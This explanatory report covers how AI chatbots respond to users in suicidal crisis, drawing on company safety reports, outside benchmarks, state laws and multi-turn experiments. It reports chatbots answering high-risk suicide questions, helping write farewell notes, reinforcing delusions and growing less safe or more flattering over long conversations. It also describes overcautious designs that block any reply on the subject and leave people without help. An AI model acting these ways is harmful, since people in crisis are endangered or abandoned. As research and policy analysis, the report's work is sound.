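When a classifier flags a possible crisis, the model still has to reply, and the operator must already have decided what else the user will see. Most public information about this stage comes from the companies, which describe their methods fairly openly but also choose the tests they use to report success.

### From a written policy to a trained reply

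Training starts with a written policy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls these policies "taxonomies", meaning detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like and which replies are ideal or undesired. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies to sample messages, rating replies from different models or advising on the approach.

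Suppose a user writes that his family would be better off without him. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that clinicians treat the feeling of being a burden as a warning sign. During post-training, the model might generate three replies to this message. One only agrees that he must be exhausted. Another gives only a crisis number. The third acknowledges his pain, asks whether he is thinking of killing himself, and offers the number. A grader scores each reply against the policy, and training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

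This method is called reinforcement learning. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in a December 2025 safeguards report that it uses the method. The rewards come partly from people's feedback and partly from data that Anthropic generated from its own idea of Claude's character, with advice from in-house experts.

A grader can be a person or another language model, and the trained model learns whatever the grader rewards. If the scoring rules give full marks to any reply containing a crisis number, the third reply earns no more than the second. A bare phone number could also pass one of the measures in OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card (the safety report published with a model), because the grading models check only that a reply contains nothing the policy forbids. The standard behind OpenAI's October figures also covers what a good reply should contain.

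### What the app adds

ChatGPT displays local crisis lines, and OpenAI moves sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considers safer. Claude's app runs a classifier over active conversations and shows a banner with crisis services supplied by ThroughLine, a company with a network of helplines in more than 170 countries. Meta was more restrictive with teenagers. In September 2025, Little Apple Post (2025) reported that Meta was blocking its chatbots from discussing suicide, self-harm and disordered eating with teenagers and directing these users to expert resources instead.

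If a parent has linked an account to a teenager's, OpenAI may notify the parent when its software and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, according to the company's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The parent can't read the conversation.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that extended the idea to adults in May. A user nominates another adult, who must accept within a week. If the monitoring system later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small trained team then reviews the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message saying that self-harm came up, without details of the chat.

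OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred such cases to the police, or that connected a user in crisis directly to a human helper rather than showing a crisis line for the user to call.

### OpenAI's October 2025 figures

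OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is roughly 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It warned that the estimates could change materially, because small differences in measurement greatly affect them when cases are this rare.

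The report compared the August 15 version of GPT-5 with an update launched on October 3. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders found that compliance with OpenAI's policy rose from 77% to 91%. Clinicians who compared 630 replies on these subjects found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies in live traffic fell by 65%.

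ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* misread the 91% score when it reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time. OpenAI had picked test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, and a reply can fail for reasons other than omitting a helpline. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but the report doesn't give it. A 65% fall in that rate could be from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one relevant conversation a week, 42,000 bad conversations a week would remain in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

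The size of the improvement also depends on the test. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card and its later GPT-5.1 card both report scores for the same two versions on conversations that express an intent to self-harm.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 difficult conversations, October report | 77% | 91% |
| Self-harm intent, GPT-5 addendum | 87.4% | 93.3% |
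| Self-harm intent, GPT-5.1 card | 89.3% | 89.3% |

The gain is fourteen points on one test, six on another and zero on the third. OpenAI had said its new evaluations might change, and a revised test set or grader could explain the difference between the two cards. The GPT-5.1 card does show a gain on requests for self-harm instructions, from 85.8% to 94.3%. The update probably improved the model, but no single one of these numbers is a reliable measure of how much.

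Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. An automated grader can apply a policy very consistently, but a 91% score means 91% agreement with OpenAI's version of a standard that many clinicians would have written differently.

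### Anthropic's scores and the newer system cards

Anthropic ran three kinds of test for its December 2025 report, all without Claude's usual system prompt. The first used artificial single messages, including requests that showed clear risk, harmless questions about subjects such as prevention research, and ambiguous requests. The second used conversations over several turns and checked, among other things, whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. In the third, newer models continued real conversations from the middle. Users had shared these conversations as feedback, and older Claude models had handled some of them badly.

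| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Conversations over several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Judged by the first test alone, Opus 4.1 would have seemed to need little further improvement. Anthropic describes the third test as harder than the second, yet Opus 4.5 did better on it, so it is hard to judge a test's difficulty from scores unless several models have taken it. Every model refused fewer than 0.1% of harmless questions, which is some evidence that Anthropic did not achieve safety by having Claude avoid the subject.

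In its safeguards report and published protocol, Anthropic does not give the sensitivity or specificity of the classifier that triggers the banner, though the banner is the part of the system that most directly makes the referral SB 243 requires.

By 2026, the single-message test could barely distinguish between models. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 99.3% of risky messages without a system prompt and to 100% with the one used on claude.ai. That prompt also improved results in longer conversations about self-harm, but it raised refusals of harmless questions from zero to 0.45%.

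Anthropic reported that some of Claude Fable 5's responses about suicide and self-harm were worse than its predecessors', and that updates to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed the problem. Other companies that pay to use the model don't automatically get that prompt, so a companion app built on it would start from the weaker behaviour. The app's operator, who carries the legal duty, would have to write and test its own instructions.

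OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes self-harm tests in which the user's intent is typically clear only from the whole conversation. Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol across all these test sets and on self-harm tests for users under 18. OpenAI again warned that error rates on its difficult examples do not represent ordinary traffic.

Google relies more on redirection. Saltz and Leibowicz compared companies' public policies in February 2026 and cite the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, which describes a filter for "dangerous" content, including self-harm. If the filter rates a prompt as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini directs the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. The comparison describes Google's policy but does not score it, so it can't be used to rank Gemini against Claude or ChatGPT. Participants at the workshop for which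 Saltz and Leibowicz prepared the primer, including AI company staff, broadly agreed that it was not good enough for companies to grade their own systems by their own rules.

### The protocols operators have published

California's SB 243 requires operators to publish "details" of their crisis-response protocols but does not specify how much detail. Three published protocols differ a good deal. Anthropic's is undated and does not name the law. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for the chatbot Pi, cites the relevant section of the state's code. MatchWell's *Safety Protocols* (2025) covers companion chatbots that the company calls Digital Twins. It appears on a general web-hosting address, so the page may belong to a test copy of the company's site.

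| | Anthropic | Inflection AI | MatchWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, fiction centred on them, or a user trying to help someone else | Self-harm or suicide-related content | "Self-harm signals" |
| Referral | Banner with 988, a text line and regional services | Encouragement to seek support, and local services | 988, a text line and emergency services |
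| The conversation afterwards | Claude stays supportive and encourages human contact | Pi acknowledges distress, but may pause the chat | The system blocks replies |
| Basis for the method | In-house experts, outside partners and regular evaluation | The company's own safety tests and example replies | Filters and regular review of the law's requirements |

None of the three gives an alarm threshold or an error rate, or names the evidence-based method it uses to measure suicidal ideation. A parent or regulator could learn what the user should see, but not how often the system will fail to show it. The three also differ on the most important clinical choice, which is whether to continue the conversation. After the same message, Claude would keep talking, Pi might pause, and a Digital Twin would stop replying.

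### How much of this the laws caused

Crisis referral is much older than the chatbot statutes. Search engines have shown helpline numbers for over a decade, and ChatGPT was already directing suicidal users to helplines when Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. That month, OpenAI acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of content, and said it was adjusting their thresholds and working on how ChatGPT handles long conversations. Axios reported further plans a week after the lawsuit. OpenAI released an improved model on October 3, ten days before California's governor signed SB 243. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had already introduced parental controls and a self-harm detection feature, and that Character.AI had added a disclaimer that its chats are fictional.

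This order of events doesn't rule out legal influence. AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to January 30, 2025, so companies had months to prepare. But they also faced other pressures. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025, and bereaved families testified before Congress, as Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) recounts. In December, 42 state attorneys general wrote to the major developers about flattering and delusional replies. These pressures came too close together to separate their effects by timing alone, though the lawsuit is the most likely trigger for OpenAI's autumn changes.

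The statutes' influence is clearest in companies' documents. Inflection AI and MatchWell both dated their protocols in the last ten days of December 2025, just before SB 243 took effect, and the headings in MatchWell's protocol largely follow the duties the act imposes. For a small operator that nobody has sued, the statute may well be the main reason to have a protocol.

Some safety features came before the laws that address them. OpenAI was already alerting parents about a year before California enacted SB 1119, which includes parental notices among its crisis measures. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature goes further than the act, whose notice covers only children. A company might add such a feature to prepare for future laws, to defend itself in court, or because clinicians recommended it. OpenAI gave only the last reason in its announcement.

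### What a count of referrals rewards

SB 243 requires operators to report a yearly count of crisis referrals, but California lawmakers had considered a more informative measure. An earlier draft, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*, would have required operators to report how often suicidal ideation occurred, including when the chatbot had prompted it, and to undergo regular outside audits. The final act has neither requirement.

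The remaining number depends heavily on product design. Claude's banner also appears for novelists and people worried about a friend, so Anthropic's count would include many users who are not at risk. An operator that shows a banner after every alarming message would report more referrals than one that shows it once per conversation, even if their users were identical. The act does not say whether a helpline mentioned in the model's own words counts as a "notification". Hanson points out in *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that the cases missing from the count are likely to include passive statements about death. It would be more useful to count how many people tapped the link, or how many cases were missed in a reviewed sample.

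### Referral, conversation or pause

SB 243 also asks operators to report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Lawmakers probably meant replies that encourage suicide, since the act's main duty concerns producing harmful content. Read literally, though, the phrase covers any reply on the subject, including a question about whether the user is safe. The easiest way to comply with the literal reading is to block the model's reply and display a phone number. Ateev Mehrotra, a physician and researcher at Brown University, said in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Study warns AI chatbots may mishandle suicide-related questions* that one could imagine risk-averse lawyers advising, "Anything with the word suicide, don't answer the question."

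Research on screening has generally found that asking people about suicidal thoughts does not make those thoughts more likely. Question, Persuade, Refer, a common training programme for the public, teaches volunteers to ask directly whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, and then to help them find care. Saltz and Leibowicz note that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. A clinician and patient write a safety plan together, and it covers warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to put dangerous means out of reach. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider personally introduces the patient to the next, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. Some people avoid helplines because they fear that the police will come or that a hospital will hold them against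 their will. If a chatbot gives them the number and stops responding, it may end the only conversation they were willing to have.

This evidence comes from people, most of them trained, and a chatbot can fail in ways they usually don't. It may agree with a user's hopelessness, or continue for hours where a volunteer would have brought in a colleague. Asking about suicidal feelings is also very different from discussing methods. In its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry*, the Jed Foundation asks for a warm handoff when a young person is in distress, but wants systems to interrupt every time methods come up, including in role play. An operator can follow both recommendations if its filters distinguish suicidal feelings from methods, but a rule against any "response about suicidal ideation" gives it no reason to make that distinction.

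In April 2026, California lawmakers considered requiring chatbots to pause conversations with users in crisis. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the bill as introduced would have required the chatbot to respond to a first credible crisis statement with a warning and ways to reach 988. After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. The bill's author argued that a pause treats the danger as urgent and directs people to trained help. Unlike a banner, it would also involve a human. But the review could be slow. Even OpenAI, which has a dedicated team, only aims to review its most serious alerts within an hour, and a small operator might take all night. Until the review was finished, the user would have a helpline number but no replies from the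 chatbot.

Oregon requires a further step when users keep expressing suicidal thoughts, which leaves more room for clinical judgement. That step could be a direct question about immediate danger, a button that starts the call, or an offer to contact someone the user has named. Meanwhile, the model would keep talking with the user but refuse to discuss methods. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists contradictory state mandates among the industry's difficulties, but an operator could satisfy both Oregon's rule and the sensible reading of California's with this design. In the operator's annual report to California, the whole sequence might count as one referral, the same as showing a phone number and then blocking the chat.

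## Outside audits with test questions and simulated patients

Researchers outside the chatbot companies have tested crisis responses in two main ways. In a fixed-question test, they send each chatbot the same questions many times and use clinicians' judgement to rate the answers. In a simulated-patient test, a person or another language model plays someone in distress for several turns. A judge then scores the conversation against a rubric, a written list of what good and bad replies contain.

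Fixed questions make chatbots easy to compare because each one receives the same text, but they don't test how a chatbot handles the user's replies. Simulated patients can test this, although the results depend on how realistic the patients are.

### The RAND study of 2025

Ryan McBain and colleagues at the research institute RAND published the best-known fixed-question test on August 26, 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. They used 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, ranging from statistics and policy to requests for therapeutic guidance. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide related questions, study finds*, thirteen clinicians rated how far a direct answer to each question could help someone harm themselves, and their average ratings divided the questions into five levels of risk. The researchers put every question to ChatGPT, Claude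 and Gemini 100 times each, for a total of 9,000 answers. Repetition matters because a single answer is weak evidence of how a chatbot usually responds.

HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* (2025) reported that the chatbots generally did well at the two ends of the risk scale, where the right behaviour is clearest. A chatbot should answer a question about national statistics but not one that could directly help someone die. The chatbots were less reliable in between. ChatGPT gave direct answers to questions in the second-highest risk level 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, while the chatbots tended to avoid questions from people looking for therapeutic help.

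These figures describe products that the companies have since replaced. The study also used only single-turn conversations, as FOX 10 Phoenix noted, so it could not test whether a chatbot asks a follow-up question or remembers a warning sign.

### How a simulated-patient test works

In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated-patient test that anyone can download and run. They all work for Spring Health, a mental-health company. They wrote 100 patient profiles: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each profile also specifies traits such as the patient's age, social isolation and willingness to disclose suicidal thoughts. A language model plays every patient twice, in conversations of up to 30 turns.

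A second model reviews the conversations and judges whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked clarifying questions about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive, and respected the limits of what an AI should do. For each of these five points, the judge answers a series of narrow questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most harmful failures. If a chatbot detects a hint of suicidal thinking but never asks about it, for example, the judge records the rating assigned to that failure and moves on to the next point. A chatbot earns the top rating on a point only if the judge finds none of the listed failures.

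To validate the judge, practising clinicians rated the same simulated conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.77, and the automated judge agreed with them at least as closely. These clinicians were much more consistent than those who rated OpenAI's replies, which Belli and colleagues attribute to the narrow questions. Such agreement shows that people apply the rubric in the same way, but the rubric itself could still be mistaken. The team expects to revise the rubric as clinical opinion changes.

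### The August 2026 evaluation

On August 31, 2026, Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published a much larger simulated-patient test. The test included more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 variants of models released from May 2024 to July 2026. The conversations averaged about ten turns each and contained over a million messages in total. The simulated users showed signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

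Recent models did far better than older ones. Transluce found almost no cases of recent models endorsing or facilitating suicide, and they connected users with human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because the newest models vary so much, a companion app that uses another company's model could change its failure rate more by switching suppliers than by working on its system prompt for months.

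Many of the remaining problems arose when the user's situation looked like a practical task. Recent models still role-played or wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and in a few conversations they helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) adds that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, with a model recommending support and then supplying the requested text anyway. Such a reply would pass a test that checks only for a crisis line.

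Clinical experts have not agreed on how a model should handle such requests. Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area, and it treats half of its 14 behaviours as exploratory because their effect on people in crisis is less well understood. Novelists and bereaved people write about suicide too. A chatbot could ask whether the story is about the user before continuing, and a novelist would only have to send one extra message.

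### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A reply can avoid every harmful statement and still leave out most of what a clinician would want in it. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how well replies from 25 models meet clinicians' criteria. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, of which 299 have one user message and nearly all the others have three. Each conversation has its own rubric of six to twenty yes-or-no criteria, which the clinicians weighted by importance. The score is the share of the total weight that the final reply earns. If the weights add up to 100 and the reply misses only one criterion, worth 15, it scores 85%.

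The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Reference replies that clinicians had written or revised scored 98.7%, although the clinicians could see the rubric. Scores varied widely by type of criterion.

| Type of criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Does not moralise | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
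| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offers usable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalates | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Includes safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The last row is weak evidence of a clinical failing because the software that drafted the rubrics put a disclaimer criterion into every one, and clinicians hardly agreed on whether replies met it. The gap in de-escalation is more serious. Urgency made little difference to the models' scores, which averaged 70.0% when the user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was acting on it.

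Among the replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis, 35.3% missed at least one criterion for resources, such as naming the specific crisis service the situation called for. That figure overstates how often users would be left without help. When Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations, 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. Some of the misses resulted from the scoring rule, since a chatbot could fail if it gave a number in its first reply but did not repeat it in its last.

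Three language models judged each criterion by majority vote. On a sample of 75 conversations, their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians' at 0.73, while the clinicians agreed with one another at 0.64. A majority vote removes some of the random error in any one rater's answers, so the higher figure doesn't show that the models judge better than clinicians. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

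Longer replies tended to score higher, probably in part because they have room to meet more criteria. The leading model's replies had a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and it fell from first place to seventh after a statistical adjustment for length. A developer that used such a rubric as the reward in post-training would risk teaching its model to write long replies that someone in acute distress may not read.

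In another experiment in the same study, the researchers took criteria that a model had failed, found replies that met them, and asked the model which reply was better to send. They then showed it the criterion and asked again. For 85% of the weight lost on these criteria, the model had not preferred the reply that met the criterion but could identify it once shown the criterion. It failed to tell the replies apart for only 4.1%. Part of the effect came from the replies used for comparison, because models preferred the alternative 34.0% of the time when another model had written it, up from 10.4%. Still, the result suggests that developers could close much of the gap by changing what their graders reward, without waiting for more capable models.

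Filters can make matters worse. One model's service returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations with increasingly agitated users, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusal would count all these empty responses as successes.

### Indirect signs of risk

Several smaller tests found that chatbots handle hints of risk poorly, as the accuracy studies found with classifiers. Mpathic, a Seattle company, had clinicians lead the design of a benchmark on suicide and eating disorders and ran it on six major models. Axios reported that the models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or built up slowly. *Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, drew more than 2,000 user messages from 12 public datasets and found that models handled indirect signals poorly and relied on formulaic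 replies. Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses technology for families, described chatbots that pursued medical explanations while missing signs of a psychiatric emergency.

The results are compatible with Transluce's finding that recent models have improved. Transluce saw the clearest improvement with users in obvious crisis. In the remaining cases of concern, the model often had to infer that a story or letter was really about the person asking for it.

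### General assistants and companion apps

Most of these tests used general models, while the state laws mainly cover companion chatbots. In *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025, Brewster and colleagues compared both kinds of chatbot by sending them simulated messages from teenagers in crisis. HealthDay reported the results in *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots*.

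| Measure | General assistants | Companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 83.3% | 22.2% |
| Empathetic response | 93.3% | 42.2% |
| Recognised the need for escalation | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| Referred the user to specific resources | 73.3% | 11.1% |
| Had a content policy on self-harm | 100% | 46.7% |

Companion apps did worse even on empathy, which is supposed to be their strength. The comparison doesn't show why. Possible causes include weaker underlying models, characters whose instructions conflict with safety training, and missing filters. Clinicians didn't answer the same messages, as Science News noted in *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, so the comparison also doesn't show how far either group falls short of a trained person.

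A study of 29 chatbots found that the 24 meant for mental-health care also struggled with suicidal messages, according to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026).

Brewster and colleagues published before California's SB 243 took effect, and the large evaluations of 2026 concentrated on models from major developers. The improvement those evaluations measured may therefore not extend to the companion apps that the laws mainly target. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) tested one such app, Character.AI, by holding one open-ended conversation with each of five popular "therapist" characters. One conversation per character is enough to show that a failure can happen, but not to estimate how often.

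### Why the companies' figures are higher

OpenAI's 91% compliance on difficult conversations and Anthropic's scores above 98% on clear single messages are much higher than DistressBench's median of 71.4%, partly because that median covers 25 models from ten developers, many of them neither ChatGPT nor Claude. Another reason is that some of the companies' scores measure only whether a reply avoids forbidden content. On that narrower measure, the DistressBench median was 94.5%. The median model met every criterion in only 2.3% of conversations, so nearly all the models would have scored very poorly if passing had required a complete reply.

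The companies also write the policies against which they grade themselves, while DistressBench and VERA-MH use standards that outside clinicians helped write. The distinction between company and outside testing is becoming less sharp. In September, OpenAI released its own open benchmark, built with more than 80 licensed experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argued that most earlier evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and neglected the rest of what people discuss. Transluce relied on special access from three of the companies it was grading. It published its transcripts and a template of the agreements it signed with those companies so that others can check its scores.

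OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that newer models handled crises better, and Transluce also found improvement using tests that neither company designed.

### Real users, memory and the finished product

A language model playing a patient may not write like a real one. Early simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several polished paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues changed the instructions to get more realistic messages, but they acknowledge that there is no good standard of realism to compare them with. Therapy transcripts are a poor guide because people are usually more direct with chatbots. Transluce had better information because OpenAI and Anthropic analysed real chats and gave it anonymised patterns, which it used to adjust its simulated users. But those patterns come from ChatGPT and Claude users, and someone who has talked to the same companion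 character every night for a year may write quite differently. None of these tests measures whether a real person went on to seek help.

Simulated conversations also don't capture a long relationship between a user and a chatbot. VERA-MH starts each conversation from scratch, so it can't detect a chatbot that ignores what a user disclosed last week or uses something the user confided earlier to keep them talking.

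VERA-MH also scores only the model's text and ignores pop-ups, timers and referrals to human staff. A model that omits a crisis number would lose marks even if the app displayed the number beneath its reply, which may be all that a state's referral duty requires. Transluce, which had access to consumer apps, found that apart from the banners, models were not generally safer in the apps than through the interface that outside developers use. For the big assistants, tests of the bare model are therefore a fair guide to what the chatbot will write. That may not hold for a companion app, where a character's instructions can change the replies a great deal. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, found little clear public evidence of how deployed chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users.

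Results also go out of date. Transluce could test GPT-4o only through the developer interface, because the version that most consumers had used was no longer available. A newer version doesn't always score higher. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9% on DistressBench, below version 1.2, although Rein and colleagues caution that a service's filters can affect such comparisons.

Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that a full VERA-MH run costs about $220, so even a small operator could afford to retest after each update. But the test's 100 patient profiles are public, so a developer could train a model to do well on those in particular. Scale AI guards against this in its own test, DistressBench, by keeping half of the conversations private and running submitted models on them itself.

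## Experiments on safety in long conversations

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI said it was strengthening these safeguards and studying how to make them work across separate chats. It gave no failure rates and did not explain the cause.

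Common Sense Media, an outside tester, reported in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) that chatbots gave appropriate, scripted replies to clear mental-health prompts in brief exchanges, but that "performance degraded dramatically" in longer conversations modelled on how teenagers use them. After OpenAI added parental controls, Common Sense Media still found that ChatGPT became less safe in extended conversations.

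"Degrade" can describe two failures. A model may stop doing something it did correctly at the start of a conversation, as in OpenAI's hotline example, or it may fail to connect warning signs spread across many of a user's messages. Keeping the model's behaviour steady would fix the first failure, but it wouldn't help a model that never connected the signs.

### Why a longer conversation might be less safe

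Each turn adds to the text a model uses to generate its next reply, and researchers have proposed several ways this could weaken safety.

Early instructions may lose influence as a chat gets longer. A 300-word system prompt makes up most of the text at the start but only a tiny part after a hundred turns. Models use a mechanism called attention to weigh earlier words when generating the next one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which models paid less attention to the system prompt as the chat went on and strayed from the persona it described within a few turns.

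A model may also imitate its own earlier replies. Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they read, so one overindulgent reply becomes an example for the next. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that models facing a persistently hostile simulated user kept getting less safe even as the user's messages became milder, which suggests that the conversation history itself had an effect.

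Another risk is persona drift. Post-training teaches a model to play a helpful, level-headed assistant by default, but the model can still play many other characters. An intimate or strange conversation may pull it toward one of them.

The user's framing also accumulates over a long conversation. If a user writes thirty times that nobody cares about him, those messages make up most of what the model reads about his life. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that when users kept raising alternative explanations, models became less committed to their initial answer and worse at recognising a correct one. Models can similarly become more flattering as a conversation continues.

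Finally, Salmani and Lewis point out that developers do most safety training on short examples with a single prompt. A model can become very good at answering an alarming first message without any training on how to answer the eightieth message in a conversation.

Several of these causes can operate at once, so researchers can't tell which are responsible just by observing that a chatbot gets worse over a long chat. To separate them, experiments have to hold some of them fixed.

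### The same facts in one message or in many

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) varied how models received the same information. They took 600 tasks, such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems, and split each one into pieces. A model received either the original instruction, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, or the pieces one at a time from a simulated user. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations.

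Models kept 95.1% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one bulleted list, so splitting up the wording did little harm. When the pieces arrived over several turns, performance fell by 39% on average. The models could often still do the tasks, since their scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled.

Spreading the instruction over just two turns caused the same problem in a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed at missing details, attempted a full answer too early and then built on their mistakes. The models also relied too heavily on the first and last turns and neglected the middle, rather than steadily losing whatever came first.

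In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a loss of capability. A method designed to close that gap significantly reduced the drop. This explanation fits missed signs of distress well. Someone who mentions sleeping badly while asking for a recipe has asked only for a recipe, so a model may be able to recognise the problem but not treat it as part of the request.

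For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers in London to write nine scenarios, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity each. All nine used the same 21-turn chat about everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with a few ingredients. The user dropped five hints of the problem, either all in the last message or one at a time at turns 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. In the depression scenarios, the hints were poor sleep, poor appetite, low motivation, trouble concentrating and withdrawal from other people.

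Two of the support workers decided independently how strongly a model should respond in each scenario, from gently suggesting support to setting the task aside to deal with the danger. When the two disagreed, the researchers used the weaker response as the standard. The way the hints arrived barely affected the support workers' expectations, but it strongly affected most of the models.

| Model | Met the standard, hints together | Met the standard, hints spread out | Suggested at least some support, hints spread out |
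|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Both versions of the chat lasted 21 turns, so length alone can't explain the difference. There was also no system prompt whose influence could fade. The most likely explanation is that most of the models responded mainly to the latest message and made little use of the earlier hints. A large drop is avoidable, since the two Claude models didn't have one. Peart and colleagues suggest that company guidelines may play a part, since under Anthropic's guidelines Claude should protect users' interests even when users haven't raised them, while OpenAI's December 2025 guidelines put more weight on what the user has asked for. They can't test this explanation with their data.

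The models would probably do better in use than the 3% figures suggest. The researchers scored only the last reply, so a model that had suggested seeing a doctor at turn 11 got no credit unless it repeated the suggestion there. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning and tested them without the classifiers and memory that consumer apps add. The automated judge was a Claude model, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the 84-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5. One of the researchers scored 80 replies without knowing how the hints had arrived and agreed with the judge very closely (0.93, where 1 is perfect).

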